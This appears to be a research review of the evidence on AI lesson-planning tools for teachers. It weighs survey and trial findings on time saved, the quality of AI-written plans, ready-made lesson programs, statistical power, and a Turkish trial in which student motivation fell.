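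Recruitment probably favored satisfied users. ImpactEd and Oak advertised the survey on their own social media accounts, as well as through paid advertisements and a survey company, and 716 of the 1,032 respondents used Oak. Some of the answers are also hard to believe. Among respondents who reported saving time, the median estimate was two hours a week even for those who used Oak once a month or less, which would mean that each visit to the website saved a full working day.

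ImpactEd also asked users and non-users how many hours they had spent on planning in their latest full working week. It matched 303 users with 303 non-users by job role and type of school. The users had spent 13.6 hours and the non-users 9.6, a statistically significant difference. Most users said that Oak reduced their planning time, but this comparison alone could be read as showing that it adds four hours a week.

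Neither conclusion is safe. ImpactEd suggests that teachers with heavy workloads turn to Oak for help. This is plausible, and it would make users look busier even if Oak saved them time. ImpactEd also suggests that users are more often new to teaching, but this can explain very little of the four-hour gap. Early-career teachers made up 8% of users and 3% of non-users. For that difference alone to produce the gap, each early-career teacher would have to spend about 80 hours a week more on planning than other teachers. Adapting Oak's slides to a particular class may also use up some of the time saved.

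Benton (2025) presents Oak's earlier findings on Aila alone in *How is Aila impacting teacher lesson planning practices, workload and expertise?* Almost two-thirds of the users surveyed said Aila had cut their workload or freed time for other parts of the job. They reported savings of 1 to 15 hours, but Benton does not specify the period. One secondary teacher told Oak that a new lesson usually took half an hour to plan and that Aila cut this to between 5 and 10 minutes. In the later trial, teachers used Aila for just under two lessons a week. At this teacher's rate, they would have saved 35 to 45 minutes, close to the trial's 49 minutes. Keen users may therefore be right about how much time Aila saves on a lesson, while weekly totals depend mostly on how many such lessons a teacher has.

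### Why the trials found smaller savings

The four best-known figures describe different people and different work.

| Time saved per week | Whose time | Work counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 hours (Walton Family Foundation and Gallup) | Teachers who use AI at least weekly | Six tasks, including grading and administration | Their own idea of the time needed without AI |
| 4 hours (ImpactEd) | Oak users who said their workload fell | The whole job | Their own idea of the time needed without Oak |
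| 49 minutes (Aila trial) | Teachers assigned to Aila, whether or not they used it | Planning, all primary subjects | Teachers without Aila, who could use other AI |
| 25 minutes (ChatGPT trial) | Teachers assigned to ChatGPT | Preparing Year 7 and 8 science | Teachers without generative AI |

Much of the gap between Gallup's figure and the Aila result comes from who was counted. Gallup averaged only teachers who chose to use AI every week, which leaves out most of those who find it useless. The trial averaged everyone in the Aila group, including the 19% who never opened it. The 1.8 hours for all American teachers is therefore a fairer comparison with the trial.

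The range of work covered explains more of the gap between the surveys and the trials. Three of Gallup's six tasks (worksheets, assessments and modified materials) would count as lesson preparation in the trials, and the other three mostly would not. If half of the 1.8 hours comes from those three tasks, they save about 54 minutes, close to the 49 minutes in the Aila trial. The match is partly luck, because Gallup did not publish the hours for each task, the countries differ, and the trial measured only what Aila added to other AI tools. Still, a survey average of nearly six hours and a trial result of 49 minutes can both be roughly right. The ChatGPT trial covered even less work, about five hours of teaching a week. At the same rate, a teacher with 20 hours of lessons would save about an hour and 40 minutes.

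Memory is a bigger problem in surveys than in trials, although both rely on what teachers report. A teacher keeping a trial diary has to remember how long she worked that week. A teacher answering Gallup's survey also has to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, which she never observed. She may remember a worksheet that AI produced in ten seconds and forget one she gave up on. If six such estimates are all wrong in the same direction, the errors add up in the total.

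Surveys like these also have no comparison group of similar teachers working without the tool. A teacher who has just started using a chatbot could easily credit it with a fall in planning time that would have happened anyway. In the ChatGPT trial, planning time fell in the comparison group too.

Teachers estimating the time AI saves can easily leave out the time they spend checking and correcting its output. Gallup let teachers report that AI made a task slower, but 7% or fewer did so for any task, according to Malek Ash's *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year*. Nobody asked separately about time spent learning the tool, rewriting requests or fixing mistakes. A diary of total hours should include all of that time without teachers having to think about it.

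Of these causes, selection and the range of tasks probably matter most for Gallup's figure, because a simple calculation shows that they account for most of the gap. Oak's four-hour figure is harder to defend. People who rarely visited the site still claimed to save two hours, which suggests that many respondents were expressing approval of Oak rather than counting hours.

### What teachers do with the time

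In the YouGov poll for Bett, 51% of teachers who used AI said it had eased their workload, but only 35% said they worked fewer hours. Another 55% worked the same hours as before, and 4% worked more. Government Technology reported these figures under the headline *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours*, which gets the result backwards, since about a third said their hours had fallen. At least 16% of users must have felt relief without working less. Illingworth (2026), in *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It*, usefully distinguishes how a week felt from what happened to it.

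Most of the saved time appears to go into other work, according to TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI*. That could be good for students if teachers use the time to help a child who has fallen behind, but the poll's figures on hours do not show what the other work was. Teachers who wrote comments for Gallup mentioned more detailed feedback, individualized lessons, emails to parents and getting home earlier. Oak users listed administration, marking, pastoral care and professional development. Neither survey reports how many hours went to each. Utecht, a consultant who writes about school leadership, warns that schools may fill the time with new meetings and forms.

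Users have become more divided over how AI affects their workload as its use has spread. In the 2025 edition of the same poll, 34% of users said that AI had reduced their workload and 3% that it had increased it, according to Government Technology's *Over 40 per cent of teachers feel like 'cheats' using AI*. A year later, 51% said it had reduced their workload, but Kenney reports in the newspaper Schools Week that one in ten now said it had added to it. Weekly use doubled from 26% over that year, so the newer poll includes many people who had only recently started using AI regularly.

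There is little evidence on stress and well-being. A Gallup researcher quoted in Fortune suggested that time savings could ease burnout, but the 5.9-hour calculation does not test this. Some early Aila users told Oak that they felt less stressed. ImpactEd used an established well-being questionnaire and found an average score of 45.5 for Oak users and 42.2 for non-users, compared with 43.9 for teachers nationally. Only 8% of users expected to leave education within two years, compared with 23% of non-users. These differences are large, but teachers who are worn out and planning to leave have little reason to try new resources, and matching users with non-users by role and school type does not correct for this. AI may also make some teachers uneasy. In the 2025 YouGov poll, 44% of teachers who used it felt that they were cheating or not doing their job properly.

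### What surveys can measure better

Surveys reach far more teachers than the trials do, and a wider range of them. Gallup's 2025 sample was more than eight times as large as the ChatGPT trial's and came from a panel designed to represent every kind of public school, whereas the trial's schools had volunteered. The survey also covered tasks that neither English trial measured, such as grading, analyzing patterns in student learning and administrative work.

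These surveys are also the best source on how many teachers use a tool and what they use it for, which we need to know to judge how much a trial result matters across a school system. In the 2026 YouGov poll, 76% of British teachers who used AI made lesson resources with it and 39% drafted letters, emails or reports, but only 8% used it to mark students' work. In the 2025 Gallup survey, 16% of all American teachers used it at least monthly for grading or feedback, less than half the share who used it to prepare lessons. Even a feedback tool that worked perfectly would therefore have reached few of these teachers' students.

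Repeated surveys can track changes that a ten-week trial of one product misses, including the arrival of better models. They would measure time more usefully if they asked all teachers, including those who don't use AI, how many hours they spent on each task in the past week, and asked them again a year later. Researchers could then compare teachers who started using AI during that year with those who did not. Keen teachers would still differ from reluctant ones, but teachers would not have to guess how long a worksheet would have taken without a chatbot.

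## What AI-written lesson plans contain and how teachers use them

Some researchers collect AI-written lesson plans and grade them, because surveys and diaries of planning time don't measure a lesson's quality. *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (Trust, Maloy and colleagues, 2025) did this for civics plans from ChatGPT with the GPT-4o model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot. In August 2024, the researchers asked each chatbot for a lesson plan and a "highly interactive" lesson plan on each of the 53 standards (short statements of what students should learn) in Massachusetts' eighth-grade civics curriculum. Gemini refused some topics, including elections. In all, the researchers got 310 plans containing 2,230 activities.

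They sorted the activities using Bloom's taxonomy, a widely used scale of six kinds of thinking, from recalling facts to producing original work.

| Level | Example from the plans | Share of activities |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Listen to a slide presentation about elections | 45.3% |
| Understand | Write a short reflection on checks and balances | 20.7% |
| Apply | Act out a protest in assigned roles | 24.4% |
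| Analyze | Examine how political cartoons portray civic life | 3.8% |
| Evaluate | Judge from historical documents how far Native Americans influenced US government | 1.4% |
| Create | Build a profile for a career in public service | 4.4% |

Only about one activity in ten reached the top three levels, or roughly seven activities for every ten lesson plans. Whatever the topic, most plans had an opening discussion, a series of activities and a closing reflection. Asking for a highly interactive lesson did little to add activities at the top three levels. In Gemini's plans, it cut the share of "remember" activities from 61% to 43%, but the gains were at the next two levels.

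Trust and colleagues also looked for the history and viewpoints of groups such as Black Americans, women and people with disabilities, and found none in 94% of activities. This is partly to be expected, since many of the standards cover topics like the structure of state government. But one ChatGPT plan on civil rights for race, gender and disability left out the Americans with Disabilities Act, a landmark law against disability discrimination. The plans' use of technology was no better, according to Education Week (2025).

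The one-in-ten figure depends on how the researchers counted. They put role plays and debates with assigned positions at the "apply" level, though a student arguing a civil rights case may well have to analyze it. If every "apply" activity counted as higher-order thinking, the share would rise to 34%. They also counted a five-minute icebreaker the same as a half-hour simulation. When a plan listed several options under one heading, they gave the whole section the level of the most demanding option, which favored the chatbots. Gemini often ended its plans with a list of optional extension work, and almost half of its higher-order activities come from these lists.

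A bigger problem is that the study did not compare the AI plans with human-written ones. Trust and colleagues cite earlier research that found low to moderate quality in materials from Teachers Pay Teachers, an online marketplace where many teachers buy lessons, so a chatbot's plan may be no worse than the one it replaces. Two of the researchers summarized the study in The Conversation under the headline *AI-generated lesson plans fall short on inspiring students and promoting critical thinking*, which also appears on Gettysburg Connection. The headline goes further than the evidence, because nobody taught the lessons to students.

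### Other subjects and factual errors

Researchers have studied newer models less. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (Liu, 2025) examined high school physics plans from five chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each chatbot wrote three plans for the same lesson on the electromagnetic spectrum, and a program classified the learning objectives by their main verbs. On average, 76% of the objectives were at the two lowest levels of Bloom's taxonomy and 17% were at the top three. The share at the higher levels ranged from zero for Gemini to 29% for Claude, although Liu describes these levels as extremely rare.

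The 17% figure does not show an improvement on the civics plans, because the two studies scored different things. Liu scored stated objectives and took each verb at face value. Trust and colleagues scored activities, and often found that students told to "analyze" something would only be explaining it. With one topic and three plans per chatbot, the differences between models could easily be due to chance. The paper also lists GPT-5 but dates the plans to June 2025, before OpenAI released that model, so either the date or the list of models is wrong.

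Liu found no factual errors in the 15 plans. The paper's "hallucination index" is above zero for every model only because it also counts omissions, such as a missing value for Planck's constant. A teacher might leave that value out of a mixed-ability lesson on purpose. Liu also summarizes an earlier study by Powell and Courchesne, which found factual errors and invented resources in ChatGPT's science plans for first grade. Neither study is enough to estimate a general error rate, because each tested particular models on one subject.

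Studies of other subjects, also summarized by Liu, show more consistent weaknesses. Baytak examined 18 seventh-grade plans in four subjects and found clear objectives and a logical order, but the objectives were narrower than New Jersey's standards. Kahraman and Kıyıcı compared AI plans with Türkiye's science curriculum and found that the plans lacked checks on understanding during the lesson and adjustments for students of different abilities. Cooper compared AI music plans with human ones, a comparison the civics study lacked. Teachers struggled to tell them apart, but the human plans still scored higher, according to *GenAITEd Ghana* (2026).

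More detailed requests help with some of these faults. Dornburg and Davin gave ChatGPT five increasingly specific requests for foreign-language lessons. Plans from the first few requests sometimes had no assessment, and plans from the later ones were more complete and coherent. But the activities still did not build gradually from easier to harder thinking, a fault that a teacher might miss in a plan that reads well.

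Products made for schools have similar problems. Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families and schools, assessed Google's Gemini Teacher Assistant, Khanmigo, Curipod and MagicSchool, and rated such tools a moderate risk overall. It found that they could present one side of an issue as fact. When testers asked about the false claim that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets, neither Khanmigo nor MagicSchool pointed out that it was false. Both suggested lessons connecting economic conditions to Haitians' "survival strategies", according to CSBA. The published findings include examples of these problems but no estimate of how often they occur.

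Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* recommends that teachers upload their existing curriculum and ask the tool to adapt it, because lessons the tool writes from scratch may not fit with what comes before and after. It also warns that new teachers may lack the experience to judge the output.

Learning First, an Australian education consultancy, has more confidence in specialized tools. Its chief executive, Ben Jensen, says in EducationHQ's *Get AI out of schools* that lesson plans from general chatbots are mostly low-quality. In the consultancy's 2026 report, he and Pearson argue that AI can help teachers only if the tool is built for education and rigorously tested. The Australian blogger publicanpolicy quotes this argument in *The Classroom AI Reality Check* but doubts that specialized tools will do much better, since they too draw on existing lesson-planning habits. The Common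 Sense assessment supports the blogger's doubts, at least for products on sale in 2025.

### First drafts and finished lessons

Researchers who analyze AI-written plans usually grade the first answer to a simple request, but teachers may change that answer before they teach from it. Trust and colleagues chose short requests after asking ten local history teachers what they would type. Most wrote something broad, and only two said they would send a follow-up. Ten teachers are too few to show how most teachers work, and those who never ask the chatbot for a revision may still rewrite the plan themselves. Weak first drafts are therefore consistent with the English trials, in which panels found no loss of quality in the finished materials.

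Conversation records show how much revision happens inside the chatbot. *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (Esbenshade, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed how 2,891 teachers in Washington State used an assistant called Colleague AI between September and December 2025. Teachers averaged 12 conversations and 143 messages, or about 12 messages per conversation, apparently counting the AI's replies. A few heavy users may have raised these averages, since about half of the teachers whose classes the researchers could identify used the tool no more than four times. Frequent users were more likely to refer back to an earlier answer and ask for changes. The company that makes Colleague AI co-wrote the report. In the Turkish trial, the median conversation contained only two messages from the teacher.

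Teachers also ask AI for complete lessons less often than the content analyses might suggest. *How K-12 Educators Use AI* (2025), an earlier study of teachers' conversations with AI, found that teachers asked for an entire lesson in 13.5% of conversations, a unit (a series of lessons) in 8%, and help with a classroom activity in 45%. A teacher who wants one activity for a lesson she has already designed may avoid the formulaic structure of a full AI plan, but the activity could still involve only recalling facts.

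Some teachers keep control of the learning objectives, which would limit the effect of the low-level objectives that Liu found. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) reports on interviews with 13 teachers. Nine accepted AI-drafted lesson plans or substantial help with them, but none accepted an AI draft of the objectives. Ten allowed AI only to format objectives, suggest ideas or check the wording. The question may have influenced this result, since the researchers asked about using AI to format objectives, not to write them.

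The chatbots in the civics study are more than two years old, and a current model might include more demanding work without being asked. Repeating the same 106 requests with current models would test this. Adding teachers' own plans, without telling the graders who wrote each plan, would also provide the missing comparison between AI-written and teacher-written plans.

### Materials or advice

Most teachers who use AI seem to use it to make teaching materials. Learning First's *New data shows school systems need to act on student AI use* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 4,000 teachers and school leaders in New South Wales. Three-quarters had used AI for work, and about three-quarters of those, or roughly 56% of everyone surveyed, had used it to develop curriculum resources. In New Zealand, teachers mainly use AI to tailor resources and develop lesson plans, according to *Ready or not*,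 a report from the government's Education Review Office. In Wales, teachers told school inspectors that AI helped them make resources better suited to their pupils (Estyn, *A New Era*, 2025), though they were judging their own work.

A chatbot can also advise a teacher on what to do in a lesson. In *Practitioner Voices Summit* (2026), one teacher observed that the amount of detail in a request determines whether AI writes the lesson or helps the teacher brainstorm. Keppler, Sinchaisri and Snyder studied this difference in *Backwards Planning with Generative AI* by following 24 American public school teachers with little or no experience of generative AI through the 2023–24 school year. That autumn, each teacher used ChatGPT for 15 minutes on their own work while a researcher watched. The researchers surveyed the teachers again in January and May, receiving 17 replies each time, and interviewed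 five of them in June.

The teachers typed 201 requests in the observed sessions. Of these, 55% were for something finished, such as a quiz, another 15% were for facts or existing resources, and about 10% were for a start on something larger, such as a unit plan. About 16% were for advice or explanation, and the rest tested what ChatGPT could do. One elementary teacher asked for a five-question quiz on forces and motion, a task she already had in mind. Another asked how to explain adding a negative number to a positive one and what she could use besides a number line. After reading the answers, she decided to make a word bank for students to keep in their math notebooks, which she had not planned.

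By May, five of the 17 teachers who replied were not using AI. Of the 12 users, six said it had made them more productive and six reported no gain. The two groups asked AI for materials about equally often, averaging 3.7 and 3.5 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (weekly). But those who reported gains asked for advice much more often, averaging 3.2 against 1.7. This difference was absent in the autumn, when both groups tried a similar range of requests.

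Keppler and colleagues suggest that AI advice can help a teacher find a better activity or reassure her that her plan is sound, while finished materials from AI often need so much correction that they save little time. A calculus teacher thought he would spend most of his time rewriting ChatGPT's mathematical notation. Other teachers had better results, including a science teacher who got a two-page assignment he thought was ready for the next day's class.

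The comparison includes six teachers in each group, who rated their own productivity. The researchers counted a teacher as more productive even if she did fewer tasks in less time. They acknowledge that teachers who seek advice may be more reflective or more skilled with technology, and might have benefited whatever they asked for. Their additional analysis of how teachers worded requests is less reliable, because it lists three teachers as having gained, while the main table puts them in the group with no change.

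The English ChatGPT trial is stronger evidence on time saved. Teachers in the trial mostly asked for parts of lessons, which suggests that materials alone can save time. Advice may matter more for lesson quality, since a teacher who asks only for a worksheet will usually teach the lesson she had already planned. Keppler and colleagues propose experiments that train people to use AI in different ways. In schools, researchers could train some teachers to ask for materials and others to ask for advice first, then have a panel judge the lessons without knowing which training each teacher received.

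## Why saved planning time may not show up in test scores

A planning tool can affect learning only by changing what the teacher does. She may have more time, bring different materials to class, or know her subject and students better or worse because she planned differently. Each of these changes can help or harm learning, so a tool that reliably saves time could raise scores, lower them or leave them unchanged.

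### From saved minutes to learning

Suppose a primary teacher saves 49 minutes a week, as in the Aila trial, and spends all of it helping children one at a time. In a class of 25, each child gets about two extra minutes a week, which would hardly change the class average. If she gives all the time to two children who are struggling to read, it could help them a great deal, but the average would still barely change. If she goes home earlier instead, students benefit only if a rested teacher teaches better or stays in the job longer, and an end-of-term test is unlikely to detect that.

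Some teachers use AI tools to improve their materials and save no time. Poet and Aston describe teachers in the ChatGPT trial who wrote extra questions on topics their pupils found hard, or simplified texts for them, in about the time they would have spent planning anyway. In the trial's final survey, 42% of the responding ChatGPT users agreed that it had helped them tailor their teaching to their pupils, and 40% neither agreed nor disagreed. Teachers who improved their materials without saving time would record no saving in their diaries, though their students might learn more. A teacher who hands out a weak worksheet without reading it would record a large saving. Minutes saved can therefore be a poor guide to learning, even when teachers report them accurately.

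Teachers may also learn from planning. A teacher who writes her own lesson on fractions has to work through the problems, anticipate mistakes and remember which students were confused last week. She may do much of this while checking an AI draft, or she may skip it. The EEF says schools should consider whether a tool encourages teachers to hand over the whole task, and how that might affect their professional expertise. But a teacher who asks a chatbot to explain a topic she half remembers could learn more than she would have by planning alone.

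Researchers have measured some of these steps better than others. The English trials measured planning time and the quality of some materials, but not students' learning. They relied on teachers' own accounts of how they used the saved time, and their published results include no measure of whether teachers' knowledge of their subject or their classes improved or declined.

### Ready-made lessons in Virginia

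Expert-written lessons are a useful comparison for AI tools because they also replace part of a teacher's planning, and researchers have tested students whose teachers received them. Jackson and Makarin (2018), in *Can Online Off-the-Shelf Lessons Improve Student Outcomes?*, reported the first randomized trial of this kind. It ran in three Virginia school districts in 2013–14 and covered all 363 of their middle school math teachers, with 27,613 students.

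The lessons came from Mathalicious, a curriculum that teaches math through real-world questions. In one lesson, students use the processor speeds of video game consoles since 1977 to work out what exponential growth means. Each lesson takes two to five class periods, and teachers can refer back to it for weeks as they introduce the formal math.

The trial had three groups of teachers. One got a free license and was told that the lessons were good, but received no further encouragement. Another got the license plus support, which consisted of a launch event, email reminders, an online discussion group and webinars. The comparison group carried on as usual.

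| Compared with teachers who had no license | License only | License and support |
|---|---|---|
| Extra Mathalicious lessons taught in the year | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Effect on math scores | 0.06 SD | 0.09 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.005 to 0.125 SD | 0.012 to 0.160 SD |
| Effect on English scores | 0.03 SD | 0.01 SD |

Only the effect of the license with support is statistically significant at the usual level. English scores hardly changed, as one would expect if the gain came from the math lessons rather than from some general difference between the groups. Two districts had insisted on licenses for certain teachers, so those teachers could not be in the comparison group. When Jackson and Makarin excluded them from the analysis, the effects were 0.04 and 0.10 SD.

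The gain is large for so little use. Teachers with support spent about seven school days on the extra lessons, or 5% of the days before the state tests. That figure may be too high, because only about a fifth of teachers completed both surveys on lesson use and the researchers had to estimate the rest. If every missing answer meant no lessons, teachers with support taught an average of only 0.6 extra lessons. Jackson and Makarin argue that a few memorable lessons laid the foundation for about a third of the year's math. That is plausible, but such limited use would more easily explain a true effect near the bottom of the confidence interval.

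A gain of 0.09 SD would still be worth having because the lessons and support cost at most $431 per teacher, or less than $5 per student, with about 90 students per teacher.

### Better lessons or more time

Jackson and Makarin also built an economic model in which a teacher divides her time between planning, other teaching tasks and leisure. A ready-made lesson guarantees a minimum quality and saves planning time, but she needs some time to learn how to teach it. Scores could fall if she took all the benefit as leisure. The model's assumptions rule this out, because she cares about her students' scores and adopts a lesson only if it will not lower them.

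This assumption is harder to defend for AI drafts. The Virginia teachers chose from lessons that specialists had written and the researchers had vouched for. A teacher using a chatbot has to judge each draft herself, and she could mistake a weak one for a good one and teach a worse lesson than she would have written.

The evidence from Virginia points more toward better lessons than toward saved time. Students of the supported teachers were more likely to say that math had real-life uses (by 0.16 SD) and that their teacher promoted deep understanding (by 0.18 SD). They also reported more individual attention (by 0.14 SD), which could mean that teachers had put saved time into helping students. But Jackson and Makarin could not rule out that the extra attention came from the lessons themselves, in which the teacher guides students' work instead of lecturing. The students' answers come from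 two of the three districts, where about two thirds of students responded. When teachers explained why they had not used more of the lessons, the most common reason was lack of time, which would be odd if the main attraction had been less work.

Weaker teachers benefited most. The license with support raised scores by about 0.11 SD for the bottom 60% of teachers and had little or no effect for the top tenth. Jackson and Makarin had only one year of results, so they ranked teachers by how well their classes did during the trial, after allowing for earlier scores and other differences. Some teachers ranked as weak may therefore have had a difficult class that year. The pattern still makes sense, because a teacher whose lessons are poor gains more by replacing them.

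AI tools may not follow this pattern. An expert's lesson is equally good whoever downloads it, but the quality of a chatbot's lesson depends partly on the teacher's request and her ability to spot faults in the answer. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, reports that in the Turkish trial, the students of lower-performing teachers did worse when those teachers had AI.

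### Scripted lessons in Kenya

A program that changes more than the lesson plan can have much larger effects. In *Can Education be Standardized?*, Gray-Lobe, Keats and colleagues (2022) studied Bridge International Academies, a chain that then ran more than 400 low-cost private schools in Kenya. Bridge's teachers read from scripts on tablets. The scripts also include instructions such as when to erase the board, walk around the room or praise a student.

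More than 25,000 children applied for 10,000 two-year scholarships, and a lottery decided who got them. Based on a comparison of winners and losers, two years at Bridge raised test scores by an estimated 0.81 SD in primary school and 1.35 SD in pre-primary classes, relative mainly to public schools. The primary-school effect is about nine times the effect of the supported license in Virginia.

The scripts were only one of many differences between Bridge and those schools:

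- Principals checked on every teacher twice a day, using scripts of their own, and observed one full lesson daily.
- Bridge tested students up to seven times a year in each subject and used the results to monitor teachers and revise the lessons.
- Students had a longer school day and more Saturday classes.
- Primary classes averaged 20 students per teacher, compared with 34 in public schools.
- Bridge ran its own hiring and could dismiss teachers. It paid them between a fifth and a third of what public school teachers received, and most had no teaching certificate.

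The lottery makes it fairly certain that attending Bridge raised scores, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the scripts. Getting teachers into the classroom may have mattered a great deal. In earlier research that Gray-Lobe and colleagues cite, Kenyan teachers were missing from class on 47% of unannounced visits, and Bridge's tablets recorded when each teacher started and finished a lesson. Many teachers also did not follow the scripts closely. In a survey by two teachers' union organizations, just over half of Bridge teachers said they always did.

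The study weakens the common objection that ready-made lessons produce only rote learning. Bridge students also did better on questions that required more than recall, and no differently on a test of creative thinking. But a school that buys an AI planning tool usually keeps the same class sizes, timetable and supervision, so the Virginia results are a much better guide to how large an effect to expect. Even there, the lessons were probably better than a typical chatbot's first draft.

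### How many classes a trial needs

Effects the size of Virginia's are normal for education programs. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) reviewed 141 large randomized trials commissioned by the EEF and a US government center, with a total of more than 1.2 million students. The average effect on achievement was 0.06 SD. According to Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes*, this means that a randomly chosen student from the program group has a 51.7% chance of outscoring one from the comparison group, compared with 50% if the program had no effect.

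A trial of a planning tool needs many classes to detect an effect on test scores, because students in the same class tend to have similar scores. This is partly because they share a teacher and a school, and partly because of how the school groups its students. Testing 25 students in one class therefore provides much less information than testing 25 students with 25 different teachers.

For a trial with two equal groups, the total number of classes needed, J, is

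J = 4 × (2.8/d)² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

where d is the true effect in SD, r is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes, and n is the number of students in a class. The figure of 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% significance level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

The part in square brackets measures how much class averages vary when nobody has the tool. If 15% of the variation lies between classes, r is 0.15. The other 85% is variation among classmates, which mostly averages out over a class of 25, leaving 0.85/25, or 0.034. The total is 0.184. Detecting an effect of 0.20 SD therefore takes 4 × (2.8/0.20)² × 0.184, or about 144 classes.

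Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD requires 16 times as many classes as detecting one of 0.20 SD. Researchers can reduce the number of classes needed by adjusting for students' earlier scores, as Jackson and Makarin did. If earlier scores explain 70% of the variation in test scores, both between classes and within them, the trial needs only 30% as many classes.

| True effect | Classes needed without earlier scores | Classes needed with earlier scores |
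|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 144 | 43 |
| 0.10 SD | 577 | 173 |
| 0.05 SD | about 2,300 | about 690 |

Testing more students in each class helps much less. Even with an unlimited number of students per class, the 0.15 in the brackets would remain, and a trial without earlier scores would still need almost 1,900 classes to detect 0.05 SD.

The Aila trial was large for this field, with 464 teachers. If each had taught one class, and NFER had tested all the students and had good earlier scores for them, the trial could have reliably detected an effect as small as about 0.06 SD. If NFER assigned whole schools, as in the ChatGPT trial, the smallest detectable effect would have been larger.

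Light use makes an effect on scores even harder to detect. Suppose planning every lesson with AI would raise scores by 0.20 SD and the benefit is proportional to use. If teachers used AI for a third of their lessons, as in the ChatGPT trial, scores would rise by 0.07 SD, and a trial that used students' earlier scores in its analysis would need about 390 classes to detect the effect. If they used it for 7% of lessons, as in the Aila trial, the effect would be 0.014 SD and the trial would need about 8,800 classes. Benefits need not be proportional to use, and the Virginia lessons may have been an exception. But a quiz or a single lesson plan is less likely to improve learning in the weeks that follow than a carefully designed introduction to exponential growth.

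### Results that are not significant

Researchers sometimes treat a small trial's failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none. In *Are Lesson Plans Created by ChatGPT More Effective?* (Karaman and Göksu, 2024), 24 third-graders in Türkiye had five weeks of math lessons planned with ChatGPT, while 15 others had lessons that followed existing plans. The ChatGPT group scored somewhat higher on the final test, but the difference was not statistically significant. Liu describes this result as showing that the AI plans were "at least as effective" as the teachers' plans.

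The data are too imprecise to support that. The test statistic Liu quotes implies a difference of 0.28 SD in favor of the ChatGPT plans, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 SD worse to 0.95 SD better, so the plans could have done serious harm or a great deal of good. The interval should be wider still, because it treats classmates' scores as independent. Karaman and Göksu themselves call the ChatGPT plans effective because students who had them improved by 1.27 SD between the first test and the last, but five weeks of math lessons should raise scores on a test of the same math, whoever wrote the plans.

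Large trials can be uninformative too. In the 141 trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis reviewed, the average confidence interval was 0.30 SD wide, or 0.15 SD on either side of the estimate. If a program's true effect is 0.06 SD, a trial with that precision has about a one in eight chance of finding a significant benefit, and any significant benefit it finds will be at least 0.15 SD, more than twice the true effect. Nevill reports in *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?* that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis classed 40% of the trials' estimates as uninformative, meaning too small and imprecise to settle whether the program worked. Nevill is head of evaluation at the EEF, which commissioned 82 of the trials.

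An average effect can also be near zero because gains for some classes cancel out losses for others. A planning tool might improve weak teachers' materials while leading strong teachers to think less about their classes, or the reverse. Detecting such differences takes even more classes than detecting an average effect, because researchers have to compare parts of the sample with each other.

The confidence interval is therefore more informative than whether the result is significant. Suppose two trials of a planning tool both estimate an effect of 0.01 SD. A trial with 690 classes and good data on earlier scores would have an interval from about −0.025 to 0.045 SD, which rules out all but small effects in either direction. A trial with 144 classes and no earlier scores would have an interval from −0.13 to 0.15 SD, so the tool could still raise scores more than most education programs do,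 or lower them substantially. Both sets of researchers would report "no significant effect". Neither trial would show that the average effect was zero, and only the larger one would show that any effect was small.

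## Trials that tested the students of teachers given AI planning tools

At least two research teams have given AI planning tools to randomly chosen teachers or schools and then tested the students. In a chain of private schools in Türkiye, students became less motivated, and average exam scores did not change significantly. In public schools in Bogotá, Colombia, early results from 29 schools point to higher math scores, but the researchers did not choose those schools at random.

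### The Turkish trial

Sungu and colleagues ran their trial in 14 middle and high schools in the spring of 2025, with 193 teachers and 2,816 students in the final analysis. They assigned whole subject departments to teach with or without the tool, because teachers in a department often share materials. According to publicanpolicy, the schools had 85 such departments. One school's math teachers might get the tool while its history teachers did not. In *Efficient ≠ Good*, Kirschner, an educational psychologist, reports that the data cover more than 14,000 student-course pairings, or about five courses per student. Many students probably rated some courses taught with the tool and others taught without it.

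The researchers divided the departments into three groups. Teachers in the first group taught as usual, those in the second got the tool, and those in the third got the tool plus weekly reminders with statistics on their own use of it. The main results combine the two groups that had the tool.

The tool was a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on a database of materials from Türkiye's official curriculum. It had ready-made settings for planning, homework, exams, common misconceptions, feedback, administrative messages and adapting work for students at different levels. Teachers received an hour of training and had the tool for ten weeks.

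Students whose teachers had the tool rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Sungu and colleagues combine these ratings into a measure of intrinsic motivation, or interest in a subject for its own sake. This measure fell by 0.11 SD, and the effect was larger among students whose teachers had used AI heavily before the trial. Students' confidence also fell on average, but Kirschner notes that this result was statistically less certain.

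An outside body ran the exams, so differences in how strictly teachers graded cannot explain the results, as Barshay (2026) notes in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*. Average scores did not change significantly, but among students of lower-performing teachers, scores fell by 0.129 SD and confidence by 0.183 SD, according to Kirschner. That drop in scores is larger than the gain from the supported lesson licenses in Virginia. Students of stronger teachers had no statistically reliable loss and may have gained slightly.

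The lack of a significant average effect is only weak evidence that the tools did no harm. If half of the students lost 0.129 SD and the rest were unaffected, the average loss would be about 0.06 SD, which a trial with 85 departments could easily fail to detect.

### How firm the results are

Many students scored near the top of the exams, which makes the results for strong classes hard to interpret. A student who would have scored 98 out of 100 without the tool has almost no room to improve, and she could learn a little less and still answer most of the questions correctly. The exams may therefore have missed both gains and losses in the strongest classes, which could partly explain the difference between weaker and stronger teachers.

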